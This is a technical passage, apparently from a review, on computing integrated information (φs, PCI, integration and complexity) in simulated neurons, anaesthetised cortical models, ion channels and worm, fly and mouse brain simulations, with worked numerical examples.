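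In a second network, all six neurons were connected to each other, and the astrocytes set off bursts in all of them at once. Kanakov, Gordleeva and Zaikin (2020), in *Integrated Information in the Spiking–Bursting Stochastic Model*, explain the effect with a simpler model, in which a hidden switch either forces all the neurons to 1 or lets each fire at random. For example, bursts could fill 30 per cent of the time bins, and each burst could have an 86 per cent chance of continuing into the next bin.

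If each neuron fires in only 20 per cent of the bins between bursts, a burst can be detected almost as reliably from three neurons as from six. By hand calculation from the published formulas, each half then provides 0.45 bits about its own next state and all six neurons provide 0.48 bits, so integrated information across the cut is about −0.4 bits. If each neuron fires in 80 per cent of those bins, three neurons often fire together by chance, and a burst can be detected with any confidence only from all six. Each half then provides only 0.022 bits and the whole provides 0.099, so integrated information is about 0.05 bits. As in the simulated network, it rises even though the activity as a whole becomes harder to predict.

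In the simpler model, no neuron influences any other, and the positive value comes entirely from the hidden switch. If an experimenter held the switch fixed and set the neurons' states directly, φs for the six neurons would be zero. The astrocytes in the detailed simulation do change real connections between neurons, so φs might also rise there, but a whole-minus-sum value does not separate the increase due to these connections from the increase due to a shared cause.

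### Whether the pattern belongs to the machine

The choice of bins, thresholds and cells is one example of a wider problem. Gamez later examined whether a pattern of information could be enough for consciousness, whatever material holds it, in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?* He adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that physical differences become data only at a level of abstraction, a chosen set of variables with specified types.

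A researcher can thus describe one memory chip by the charge on each capacitor, by the numbers that groups of capacitors encode, or by which model neurons fired in the last 10 or 100 milliseconds. Each description could have a different value of integrated information, so a pattern in one of them may result from the choice of variables rather than from a property of the machine itself.

Gamez contrasts this with ordinary physical laws, which apply to particular physical things. Newton's equations for gravity describe masses and give wrong results for electric charges. If a pattern alone were enough for consciousness, a national economy or a muddy puddle with the right pattern would be conscious. Experiments on brains cannot easily settle whether the pattern alone is enough, because the pattern and the neurons that carry it occur together.

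Proponents of IIT can reply that their measure uses interventions, which limit how freely one can describe a system. After a recording, someone could label the successive states of almost any machine to match a neuron's spikes. But if an experimenter later put the machine into a state labelled "firing", the expected next state would usually not follow, because the labels don't affect how the machine behaves.

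This is a strong reply to the objection that the labels are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the objection that the choice of level is arbitrary. Experimenters could intervene on single neurons, groups of neurons or memory cells, and get a reliable table of probabilities each time. Within IIT, choosing among the tables requires the exclusion postulate, which interventions alone do not justify.

The reply also requires someone to intervene on the machine itself. Gamez's 2003 measure replaces neurons with noise, which is an intervention in form, but he did this in equations based on the connection weights. The same weights would have given the same Φ of 103 on any computer, so the value describes the network model and not the machine that ran it.

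## Ion channels and receptors in a simulated cortex under anaesthesia

Gamez's calculation left out everything smaller than a neuron. Anaesthetics act at that smaller scale, mainly on ion channels, which are protein pores that open to let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Some channels respond to the membrane voltage. Others are also receptors, and open when a chemical messenger from another neuron binds to them. In a conductance-based model, each type of channel has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, and a modeller can imitate a drug by changing that conductance.

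Researchers can measure how the properties of channels affect integration across a network whose units are neurons or brain regions, or they can measure integration among the channels, with the channels as the units. A drug could lower the network's value and raise the channels' value, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

### A cortical network under desflurane

In *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal*, Eniwaye, Booth and colleagues (2022) simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons with random connections. They fitted the model to recordings from the visual cortex of rats that inhaled the anaesthetic desflurane at concentrations of 0, 2, 4 and 6 per cent.

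Desflurane weakens NMDA receptors, which carry slow excitatory currents, and strengthens GABA_A receptors, which carry inhibitory ones. The researchers let a search algorithm adjust both. In a second series, the algorithm could also adjust the M-current, a slow potassium current that makes a neuron less excitable. Acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the cortex awake, blocks this current. The best fits were:

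| Simulated condition | NMDA scaling | GABA_A scaling | M-current conductance (mS/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No desflurane | 1.64 | 3.98 | 0.97 |
| 6 per cent, receptors only | 1.07 | 9.41 | 0.97 |
| 6 per cent, receptors and M-current | 1.27 | 8.13 | 1.18 |

The search for the 6 per cent values started from published estimates that desflurane weakens NMDA signalling by 20 per cent and strengthens GABA signalling by 40 per cent, and ended with GABA conductances more than twice their waking value. Eniwaye and colleagues acknowledge that anaesthetics also affect channels their model omits, and the extra inhibition may partly make up for this omission.

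They calculated integration and complexity from the spikes of 60 randomly chosen neurons in 1-millisecond bins. In the formulas, Xᵢ records whether neuron *i* fired in a bin, X is the pattern across all 60 neurons, and H is entropy:

I(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the other neurons)

Integration, I, is the uncertainty that disappears when one looks at the neurons together instead of separately. Complexity, C, is the part of the total uncertainty that doesn't belong to any neuron alone. Suppose three neurons each fire in half the bins. If all three always fire together, I is 2 bits and C is 1 bit. If two fire independently and the third fires whenever exactly one of them does, I is 1 bit and C is 2 bits. Plain synchrony therefore scores lower on complexity than on integration.

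Both formulas compare neurons within the same millisecond, so they miss any synaptic effect that arrives in a later bin. Eniwaye and colleagues searched delays of up to 5.2 milliseconds when they looked for direct synaptic effects.

As the concentration of desflurane rose, the neurons fired less often and more synchronously, both in the rats and in the model. Integration and complexity fell. The correlation between complexity and concentration was −0.73 in the rats, −0.96 in the model with receptor changes only, and −0.75 in the model that also changed the M-current. The corresponding correlations for integration were −0.55, −0.82 and −0.76. Because the recordings were noisy, only complexity at 6 per cent desflurane differed significantly in direct comparisons with the waking rats.

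This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the algorithm was set up to match integration and complexity, along with firing rate and synchrony. Some measures outside the fit also changed in the right direction, including the strength of excitatory connections as estimated from spike timing. The estimated strength of inhibitory connections fell too, even though the GABA_A conductance had doubled, because the inhibitory neurons received less excitation, fired less, and so had less effect on their targets. The direction of a change in a receptor can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in the network.

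Firing rates also complicate the interpretation, because neither I nor C can exceed the sum of the single neurons' entropies, and a neuron that rarely fires has little entropy. For 60 neurons, this sum is about 2.7 bits per bin if each fires five times a second, and about 0.7 bits if each fires once a second. An anaesthetic that only lowered firing rates would therefore lower the upper limit on both measures, and neither formula corrects for this.

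### Reversing the anaesthetic

Eniwaye and colleagues then left the receptors at their 6 per cent settings and lowered the M-current conductance in four steps to 0.40, as a large dose of acetylcholine might. The neurons fired more, their synchrony decreased, and integration and complexity rose. The pattern of functional connections between neurons became more like the waking one.

In the series where the M-current had also been changed under anaesthesia, integration and complexity ended above their waking values. The weaker M-current probably explains this, since NMDA excitation was still lower and GABA inhibition still higher than in the waking network. Its final conductance was less than half the waking value, so the simulation partly offset one abnormal condition with another rather than simply undoing the anaesthetic.

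The simulated reversal is a prediction. Other researchers have reversed the effects of the anaesthetic sevoflurane in rats with carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine, but Eniwaye and colleagues had no recordings of single neurons during such a reversal to compare with theirs. They also mention experiments in which a rodent's behaviour and its large-scale brain activity did not recover together.

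A recovery of integration in a model doesn't show which mechanism caused it. In the macaque brain model from *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026), stimulating the central thalamus restored integrated information in simulated brain scans better than stimulating the ventral thalamus. The two sites differed only in their connections to the cortex. Effects on different channels can also look alike at the population level. According to *Anesthetic action on extra-synaptic receptors* (2014), an anaesthetic's effect on one kind of potassium channel raises the firing threshold of a population, much as steady inhibition through GABA receptors does.

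### From receptors to 68 brain regions

A network of 1,000 neurons can't show how activity spreads through a whole brain. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) modelled the effects of receptors at that scale in several steps. They began by connecting 10,000 simplified model neurons at random to represent a small piece of cortex. They then derived mean-field equations from this network to describe the average activity of a population without following each neuron. Finally, they used a copy of these equations for each of 68 brain regions and linked the regions according to scans of human nerve fibres.

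The model represents each drug as a change in how long a synaptic conductance takes to fade after a spike. Propofol keeps GABA_A channels open longer, so the researchers lengthened the inhibitory decay time from 5 to 7 milliseconds. Ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, so for those drugs they shortened the excitatory decay time from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds.

Changing the decay times by a few milliseconds can switch the network from irregular firing to slow waves that last much longer than those few milliseconds. With the original decay times, the equations have two stable solutions, silence and sustained firing. When inhibition lasts longer, a smaller disturbance can push the network out of sustained firing, and at an inhibitory decay time of 7 milliseconds the sustained-firing solution can disappear.

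The slow waves also depend on adaptation, a current that builds up while a neuron fires and makes further firing harder. When the network is near the point where it can no longer sustain firing, adaptation builds up until the network falls silent. The adaptation fades during the silence, and firing can start again. The cycle resembles the alternating bursts and silences of dreamless sleep, which the researchers simulated by strengthening adaptation without changing the receptors.

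The researchers compared the whole-brain model with brain scans of 26 people before and during propofol anaesthesia. Under propofol, the regions that were active together matched the anatomical connections more closely than during wakefulness. The model reproduced this increase, the increase during non-REM sleep, and the absence of an increase under ketamine. This is better evidence for the model than a single match, because a model in which every loss of wakefulness had the same effect would have wrongly shown an increase under ketamine.

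The whole-brain comparisons don't separate the effects of the receptors from those of adaptation, because in the simulations of anaesthesia the researchers changed a decay time and also raised the adaptation parameter from 5 to 30 picoamperes. Their 10,000-neuron network switched to slow waves when they changed the decay time alone.

### How PCI turns a response into a number

To test how the simulated brain responds to a disturbance, Sacha and colleagues used the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. In a patient the procedure has five steps:

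1. A coil over the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse lasting a few hundred microseconds, which induces currents in the cortex beneath it.
2. Scalp electrodes record the response. Researchers typically repeat the pulse more than 100 times and average the recordings, according to Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*.
3. A statistical test compares the response with activity before the pulse. Each place and moment gets a 1 if the activity is stronger than chance fluctuations would explain, and a 0 if not.
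4. A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind that compresses computer files, counts how many different pieces it takes to build the resulting table of digits.
5. A formula divides this count by roughly the count that a random table of the same size and with the same share of 1s would have.

In step 4, the algorithm reads the digits in order and ends a piece as soon as the piece is no longer a copy of something earlier. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with eight 1s:

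- The repetitive string 0101010101010101 splits into 0, 1 and 01010101010101, which makes 3 pieces. After the first two digits, everything is a copy.
- The varied string 0100111010001011 splits into 0, 1, 00, 11, 101, 000 and 1011, which makes 7 pieces.

If *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of digits and *H* the entropy of the 0s and 1s, then:

PCI = *c*·log2(*L*)/(*L*·*H*)

The formula works well for long strings. At 6,000 digits, the repetitive string would still have only 3 pieces and a value of about 0.006, while a random string with equal numbers of 0s and 1s would have a value near 1.

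A response compresses well if the pulse activates only a small patch of cortex, because the table is then almost all 0s, or if it sets off the same wave everywhere, because the rows are then nearly identical. A high PCI therefore requires a response that is both widespread and varied.

Dividing by *H* makes PCI depend less directly on the number of 1s in the table, but it can inflate the result when there are very few. With 5 per cent 1s, *H* is 0.29, so the division more than triples the value.

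### PCI in patients

Researchers introduced PCI in 2013. A later variant performs similarly and takes much less time to compute, according to *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* (2024). *Beyond the brain* puts the dividing line in unresponsive patients at about 0.31.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes a test on 24 people with severe brain injuries. PCI was above the cutoff in 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients, who show limited but purposeful behaviour. The sensitivity was therefore 92 per cent, but with only 12 patients the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to nearly 100 per cent.

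The test also included 11 patients who opened their eyes but showed no purposeful behaviour. Seven had low values and four had high ones. The high values might reveal consciousness that the patients could not express, or they might be false positives. Researchers usually judge such a test against behaviour, which can't settle the question in patients who may be conscious but unable to respond. The rate of false positives is therefore less certain than the 92 per cent figure.

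A low value can also mislead. Ziemann and colleagues warn that stimulating severely damaged tissue may produce no response, even if other parts of the brain still work. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) explains that researchers therefore usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest value.

### PCI in the simulated brain

In the 68-region model, Sacha and colleagues applied a 50-millisecond input to one region in the right frontal lobe and recorded every region's firing rate for 300 milliseconds. They ran 60 simulations for each condition, each with different random noise. During simulated wakefulness, the effect of the input spread widely, and some regions became active late. During simulated anaesthesia and sleep, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the input.

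PCI was highest in simulated wakefulness, lower in non-REM sleep, and lowest under the two kinds of anaesthetic, which did not differ significantly from each other. The difference between wakefulness and GABA anaesthesia had a *p*-value of about 10⁻²⁸. This means less than it would in a study of people, because the variation between runs comes from random noise in one model with one set of connections, and running more simulations could make the *p*-value smaller.

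The result for NMDA blockers is harder to reconcile with human data. The model uses the same shortened decay time for ketamine and xenon, and its PCI was low. Sacha and colleagues compare the model with human measurements for xenon, propofol and midazolam. Under ketamine, however, Tononi and Boly report that PCI stays high in people who are dreaming vividly. The simulation therefore resembles xenon in its PCI but ketamine in how its activity matches anatomy. A single decay time evidently doesn't capture the difference between the two drugs, and using the model's PCI to judge whether a person on ketamine is conscious would probably give the wrong answer.

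The cutoff of 0.31 does not apply to the model either. Researchers established it with averaged scalp recordings, whereas the simulation gives firing rates for 68 regions in single runs. One can compare conditions within the model, but a value of 0.4 would not put a simulated brain in the same category as an awake person.

### The same index in cultured neurons

In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues tested PCI on living neurons without the architecture of a brain. They separated cells from the cortex of rat embryos and let them form new connections on 60-electrode chips. Such cultures spontaneously fire in synchronised bursts that resemble activity in sleep. The researchers compared nine cultures before and after adding carbachol, the drug that reversed anaesthesia in rats.

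Carbachol broke up the bursts. A measure of complexity in the spontaneous firing rose by about 130 per cent, but PCI, calculated from the response to 120 electrical pulses, rose by only 22 per cent. Much of that increase came from one culture, in which very few electrodes responded after the drug. This made its *H* small, and dividing by *H* inflated its PCI. Without that culture, the increase was 11 per cent and no longer statistically significant. PCI calculated from slower voltage signals instead of spikes rose only from 0.207 to 0.214.

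For comparison, they cite PCI increases of about 80 per cent in slices of cortex, which keep their original wiring, and about 100 per cent in people from non-REM sleep to wakefulness. They caution that the PCI values themselves are not comparable across cultures, slices and people. They suggest from these differences that activating drugs raise PCI substantially only if the network also has suitable connections, such as feedback loops.

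The cultures also raise a doubt about the simulated reversal of desflurane. That model, like the cultures, has random connections, and its complexity was measured from spontaneous spikes. When neurons become more excitable and less synchronised, their spontaneous activity can look more complex even if a disturbance spreads no further than before. Stimulating the model before and after the reversal would show whether this had happened.

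### One channel as a unit

In all of these studies, the units were neurons, electrodes or regions. A hypothetical ion channel illustrates what changes when the unit is a channel. It is either open or closed, and it switches in either direction at a rate of 0.5 per millisecond. After *t* milliseconds, the probability that it is in the same state as at the start is (1 + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which includes the cases where it switched and came back.

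For any chosen time step, this channel is a noisy copier like the one whose φs Mayner and colleagues calculated, so the same formula applies:

| Time step (ms) | Probability of the same state | Specification | Differentiation | φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.070 | 0.07 |
| 0.72 | 0.743 | 0.425 | 0.428 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.104 | 0.817 | 0.10 |
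| 5 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.005 |

In 0.1 milliseconds the channel almost never switches, so its present state nearly determines its next one. After 5 milliseconds its earlier state barely affects its current one. φs peaks in between, at about 0.72 milliseconds. The channel is the same in every row, so a φs value for it is meaningless without a time step.

IIT's exclusion postulate requires a single best time step, and the revised measure has one for this channel. The 2023 measure counts only specification, which approaches 1 as the time step shrinks, so it has no best time step for a channel that can switch at any instant.

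Channels in the same neuron can reach their highest φs at very different time steps. In the desflurane model, the gate of the M-current responds to a change in voltage with a time constant of 75 milliseconds. The gate of the faster potassium current has a time constant of about 1.4 milliseconds at the voltage where it is half open. If one treats each gate as a two-state unit at its half-open voltage, the fast gate has a φs of about 0.42 at a 1-millisecond step and the slow gate about 0.01. The slow gate's φs peaks at 0.43 with a 54-millisecond step, when the fast gate's φs is practically zero.

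The same approach shows that the two questions about anaesthesia have little to do with each other. Suppose a GABA_A receptor is a symmetrical two-state unit with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, which propofol lengthens to 7. This is very crude, since a real receptor opens only after GABA binds. In this model, the drug lowers the receptor's φs from 0.14 to 0.10 with 1-millisecond steps, but raises it from 0.10 to 0.19 with 10-millisecond steps. With the step that maximises φs in each case, φs is 0.43 with or without the drug. Yet simulated propofol lowers PCI in the whole-brain model.

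### Channels that share a voltage

Adding more channels makes the problem much harder. At a fixed voltage, the channels in this example would not affect one another, so φs for any group of them would be zero. In a living cell, an open channel lets a little charge in or out, which shifts the membrane voltage and so changes the chance that other channels will open. The equations of Eniwaye and colleagues include this feedback between the voltage and the channels' gates.

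A single channel has very little effect on a neuron's voltage. Suppose an open channel passes 1 picoampere into a neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads, the value that Sacha and colleagues use. The voltage moves by 0.005 millivolts in 1 millisecond. Under the desflurane model's equation for the fast potassium gate, a lasting shift of that size would change the gate's chance of being open by at most about 1 in 8,000. Two channels alone are therefore almost independent, although thousands together produce a spike. Any integration worth measuring would probably appear only in large groups, but exact calculations can handle only about a dozen units.

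It is also unclear how to treat the voltage. Holding it fixed as a background condition removes the only link between the channels. It could be a unit, but it varies continuously, and IIT's units have two states. If we leave it out and average over its possible values, the channels' current states no longer determine the probabilities of their next states, because the voltage also depends on which channels were open earlier. The calculation would then also need the channels' recent history.

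The shortcut of storing one probability per unit works with a time step of 0.01 milliseconds, because the voltage hardly changes during the step and each channel responds almost independently. In a 5-millisecond step, a whole spike can occur, so the channels influence one another within the step and the shortcut fails.

The desflurane model can't supply such a table in any case, because its gating variables are fractions between 0 and 1 that describe many channels at once. It contains no single channels to set and observe. A modeller would have to replace the fractions with individual channels that open at random. The choice of channels would also matter. Venkadesh and Van Horn (2021) point out in *Integrative Models of Brain Structure and Dynamics* that different combinations of conductances can produce similar activity in a neuron. Two model neurons could fire in nearly the same way and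 contribute equally to a network's PCI, but have different values of φs at the level of their channels.

Neither Eniwaye and colleagues nor Sacha and colleagues attempted a calculation at that level. *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* says that nobody has run the full algorithm on a realistic physical model, which would include a model of a neuron's channels.

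A more modest calculation looks possible for a handful of channels in an isolated patch of membrane. A patch one micrometre square has a capacitance of roughly 0.01 picofarads, so a current of 1 picoampere could shift its voltage by tens of millivolts within a millisecond. The channels would therefore influence one another strongly, and one could compute their φs exactly for several time steps and for each treatment of the voltage. The result would show how much the φs depend on that treatment. It would not give the φs of channels in a real neuron, where charge would spread to the neighbouring membrane and weaken the channels' influence on one another.

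## What simulations of worm, fly and mouse brains leave out

Nobody can put a living brain into every one of its states, so φs for a whole brain would have to be calculated from a model, and the model's errors would affect the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) scored existing models of animal brains on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

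Three simulations differ widely in what they include. BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, covers part of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. The largest is a simulation of a mouse cortex that an international team ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

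| | Worm | Fly | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 136 of 300 | 127,400 | about 9 million |
| Synapses | about 5,000 in the whole animal | about 50 million | 26 billion |
| Each neuron is | many compartments with ion channels | a single point without channels | hundreds of compartments with ion flows |
| Main test | recorded activity and crawling | responses to activating and silencing neurons | whether a model this large could run |

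### The worm

The first map of the worm's wiring, published in 1986, combined electron microscope images of several animals. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Later maps showed that up to half the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another, so a model built from a combined map may not match any individual worm.

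BAAIWorm divides each neuron into compartments, short segments with their own voltages, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense next. The developers could check only five neurons against direct electrical recordings, so they set the parameters of the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium imaging, a method that makes active cells glow.

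Zanichelli and colleagues report a remaining mean squared error of 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 in correlations that run from −1 to 1. This is fairly large for a model fitted to such data, although the simulated worm does crawl towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag.

### The fly

The fly model has a measured wiring diagram but very simple neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Software predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the strength per synapse. The researchers set it so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

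To test the model, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the simulation and in living flies whose neurons they had made sensitive to light. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make the flies extend their mouthparts. Four of the other 95 types also caused extension, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87 per cent, so a more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension.

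Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote, say that 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions across all the experiments were correct. The wiring clearly matters, because activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the measured connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 when the strengths were shuffled.

Some of the failures occur because no neuron in the model fires unless something activates it. In a living fly, a cell type called Phantom probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses the neurons that drive MN9. In the model, that second cell is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

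### The mouse cortex

The mouse simulation calculates ion flows and membrane voltages in every compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The team used the institute's databases of cell types and connectivity. Most of the 26 billion synapses must be estimates, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely mapped at the level of individual synapses is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons.

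The team needed up to 32 seconds of computing for each simulated second, GeekWire reports. The delay wouldn't affect a measure computed from the model's own variables, because the program stores simulated time as a variable too. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacks neuromodulators, plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections) and detailed sensory input. He said the work demonstrated feasibility, and warned that a simulation can run at this scale without being complete or correct.

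An earlier and much smaller model of the mouse visual cortex shows that a good match on some measures can hide a mismatch on others. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute checked the model's firing rates and its neurons' preferred directions of movement against recordings. A later study found that the currents flowing in and out of cells at different depths did not match the recordings. The researchers had to adjust connection strengths and add feedback connections to improve the match.

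### Which kind of match each measure needs

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as its target, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

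For integration measures, this distinction is too coarse. A model can match recorded activity, responses to interventions, or the full set of transition probabilities.

For a time-series measure, a simulation only has to reproduce the recorded activity, including how the activity of all the units at one moment relates to their activity at the next. Matching average firing rates and the correlations within a single moment isn't enough. A model can do this without resembling the brain internally. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Nothing in those networks corresponds to the worm's synapses, so we could infer little about the worm's φs from theirs.

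More recordings would help a simulation predict activity but might not show whether its parameters and structure match the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. Venkadesh and Van Horn add that different network structures, such as different combinations of ion channels, can produce similar activity.

PCI, the perturbation index used in patients, requires a model to respond to a disturbance as the brain does. The fly model comes closest, but it was mostly tested on whether a cell responds at all, whereas PCI depends on where and when the response spreads. Shiu and colleagues caution that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The model also has no activity before the pulse, so any spike would count as a response, even one that ongoing activity would hide in a living brain.

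Researchers have already collected a large set of intervention data for the worm. They activated neurons in its head with light, recorded the other neurons, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes not expected from the wiring diagram, because some chemical messages travel outside synapses. A model that reproduced these results would be a much better basis for a perturbation measure than one fitted to correlations.

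φs requires the full transition probabilities. One of the larger worm datasets has about 1,000 minutes of recordings at 1.7 frames per second, or roughly 100,000 frames, and covers about 150 neurons. If each neuron had two states, there would be about 10⁴⁵ joint states, so almost none of them would appear even once.

An experimenter might not have to set the whole network to every state. If a neuron depends directly on only ten others, 1,024 settings of those ten are enough to describe it, and the experimenter could build the full table one neuron at a time. A 2023 proposal to determine how every worm neuron responds to its inputs would take thousands of hours of experiments. For φs, the experimenter would also have to repeat each setting many times to learn how often the neuron responds, not just whether it can.

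If a model has the right transition probabilities at the level of neurons, it also gives the right responses and activity at that level, provided that its starting state and inputs are right. But a model can give the right responses and activity without having the right transition probabilities, and this difference is easiest to overlook in the treatment of noise.

### One unit with the wrong amount of noise

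The earlier example was a single unit that copies its own state imperfectly. If the real unit keeps its state with a probability of 0.744, and three models of it use 0.744, 0.9 and 1, then all three make "stay" the most likely outcome. Scored on how often that outcome occurs, each model is right 74.4 per cent of the time.

| Probability of staying in the model | Correct forecasts | Specification alone (2023 measure) | φs (2026 measure) |
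|---|---|---|---|
| 0.744 (correct) | 74.4% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 74.4% | 1 | 0 |

A model with too little noise scores too high on the 2023 measure of integration and too low on the 2026 revision, which also requires the unit to have alternatives. With no noise, the simulated unit would appear more than twice as integrated as the real one on the 2023 measure, and not integrated at all on the 2026 measure.

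When there is too much noise, with a probability of 0.6, both measures fall to 0.16. The two measures are equal for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.744. The revised measure peaks at 0.744 and falls above that, while the other rises.

Time-series measures are affected too. Many of them build on the information that one state provides about the next. This is 0.18 bits for the correct model and 0.53 bits for the model with 0.9. For the deterministic model, it is 1 bit across many runs if half of them start in each state, but 0 in a single run, because the unit never changes.

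For one unit, the error is easy to detect by comparing how often the unit and the models switch. In 100 steps the real unit switches about 26 times, whereas the model with 0.9 predicts about 10 switches and the deterministic model predicts none. A score like the fly model's 91 per cent doesn't include this comparison.

In larger systems, even the direction of the error depends on how the units are connected. Mayner and colleagues consider a system that enters one expected state with a given probability and is otherwise equally likely to enter any other state. For ten units, the system's intrinsic information, which is the upper limit on φs, peaks at 2 ibits when that probability is 0.25. In the ring of ten noisy copiers, φs peaks when the probability that the whole ring enters its expected state is about 0.52. If the true probability were 0.4 in both cases, a model with slightly too little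 noise would overestimate φs for the ring and underestimate the intrinsic information of the other system.

The worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards at seemingly random moments. According to *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers have reproduced this switching both with models that contain real randomness and with deterministic but chaotic networks. Recordings of the switches alone might therefore not be enough to tell which kind of model is right. By the revised measure, the units of a deterministic network have a φs of zero at their finest level. If they were grouped into a single unit with the states "forwards" and "backwards", that unit could again have more than one possible next state and might score much like the random model.

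### How modelling choices change the values

Researchers have directly tested some of these effects on integration measures. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise in a six-unit network and computed φs exactly, and Mediano, Seth and Barrett varied the noise that units share. Other studies tested the effects of astrocytes and of time-bin width. The effects of averaging ion channels, simplifying neurons, leaving out chemical signals and rounding numbers are inferred here from the formulas, and tests could prove some of these inferences wrong.

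Conductance-based models usually track only the expected fraction of open ion channels, which leaves out the random opening and closing of individual channels. If 100 independent channels each have an even chance of being open, the number open typically varies by about 5 around an average of 50, or 10%. For 10,000 channels, it varies by about 50 around 5,000, or 1%. Averaging is therefore least accurate in small compartments with few channels.

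Averaging out channel noise matters when a neuron is close to firing. Suppose the noise makes the voltage vary with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt around an average that is 0.65 millivolts above the threshold. The real neuron then fires about 74 per cent of the time, while the averaged model fires every time.

Modellers can add random input to make up for the missing noise, but each neuron's input has to be independent of the others'. Noise shared between neurons changes integration measures by itself, as it did in Mediano, Seth and Barrett's two-node network.

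Replacing a branching neuron with a single point would leave φs at the level of neurons unchanged if the point neuron fired with the same probability for every combination of inputs. This is hard to achieve because the effect of an input can depend on where it arrives and what else is active nearby. The fly model also can't be used to compare the φs of ion channels with that of neurons, as IIT's exclusion postulate requires, because it has no channels.

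Most of the worm's neurons are thought to send graded signals instead of spikes, so "firing" and "silent" may not describe their states well.

**Missing chemical signals and glia.** The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond a single synapse. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm simulation includes them. In the fly, Shiu and colleagues suspected that a cell type called Usnea, which their model got wrong, uses neuropeptides. They found that disrupting an enzyme Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

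Suppose two groups of neurons influence each other only through such molecules. A model without them would give the combined groups a φs of zero, because a cut between the groups would make no difference. But many neuropeptides act over minutes or hours, so their concentration would hardly change between the steps of a calculation that uses millisecond steps. A modeller could then treat the concentration as a fixed condition, as long as the neurons' excitability was right. Leaving these molecules out would matter more with longer steps.

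At least one study has tested the effect of glia directly. In a six-neuron simulation by Kanakov, Gordleeva and colleagues, astrocytes raised a time-series measure. This result doesn't show what adding glia would do to φs or to a whole-brain simulation.

Long time steps can hide fast influences, as wide time bins do. Very short steps lower the revised φs of a unit that rarely switches within one step, like the single ion channel considered earlier. A short step chosen to make the simulation more accurate may therefore be unsuitable for computing φs.

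**Numerical precision.** Near −65 millivolts, a 64-bit number can represent differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts, and a 32-bit number can represent differences of about 10⁻⁵ millivolts. Both are tiny compared with the 1 millivolt of channel noise in the example above, but in a chaotic network a rounding difference can still grow until two runs have completely different spikes. The runs' overall statistics would probably stay similar, so time-series measures and PCI should change little.

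One could test many of these inferences with existing software. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) introduced *c302*, a program that generates models of the worm's nervous system with different amounts of biological detail. They built it because nobody knew how much detail was needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour. Computing the same time-series or perturbation measure for each model would show how much the detail matters for integration, which may differ from how much it matters for behaviour.

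Such a test would have to distinguish randomness in the model's equations from randomness in the machine. The same numbers always round in the same way, so rounding gives the system no alternatives, even though it can look like noise. Programs also usually generate random numbers by a deterministic calculation. The equations may therefore give a model neuron a 74.4 per cent chance of staying silent when the contents of the computer's memory already determine whether it will.

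## Memory states in a 117-gate computer that simulates four gates

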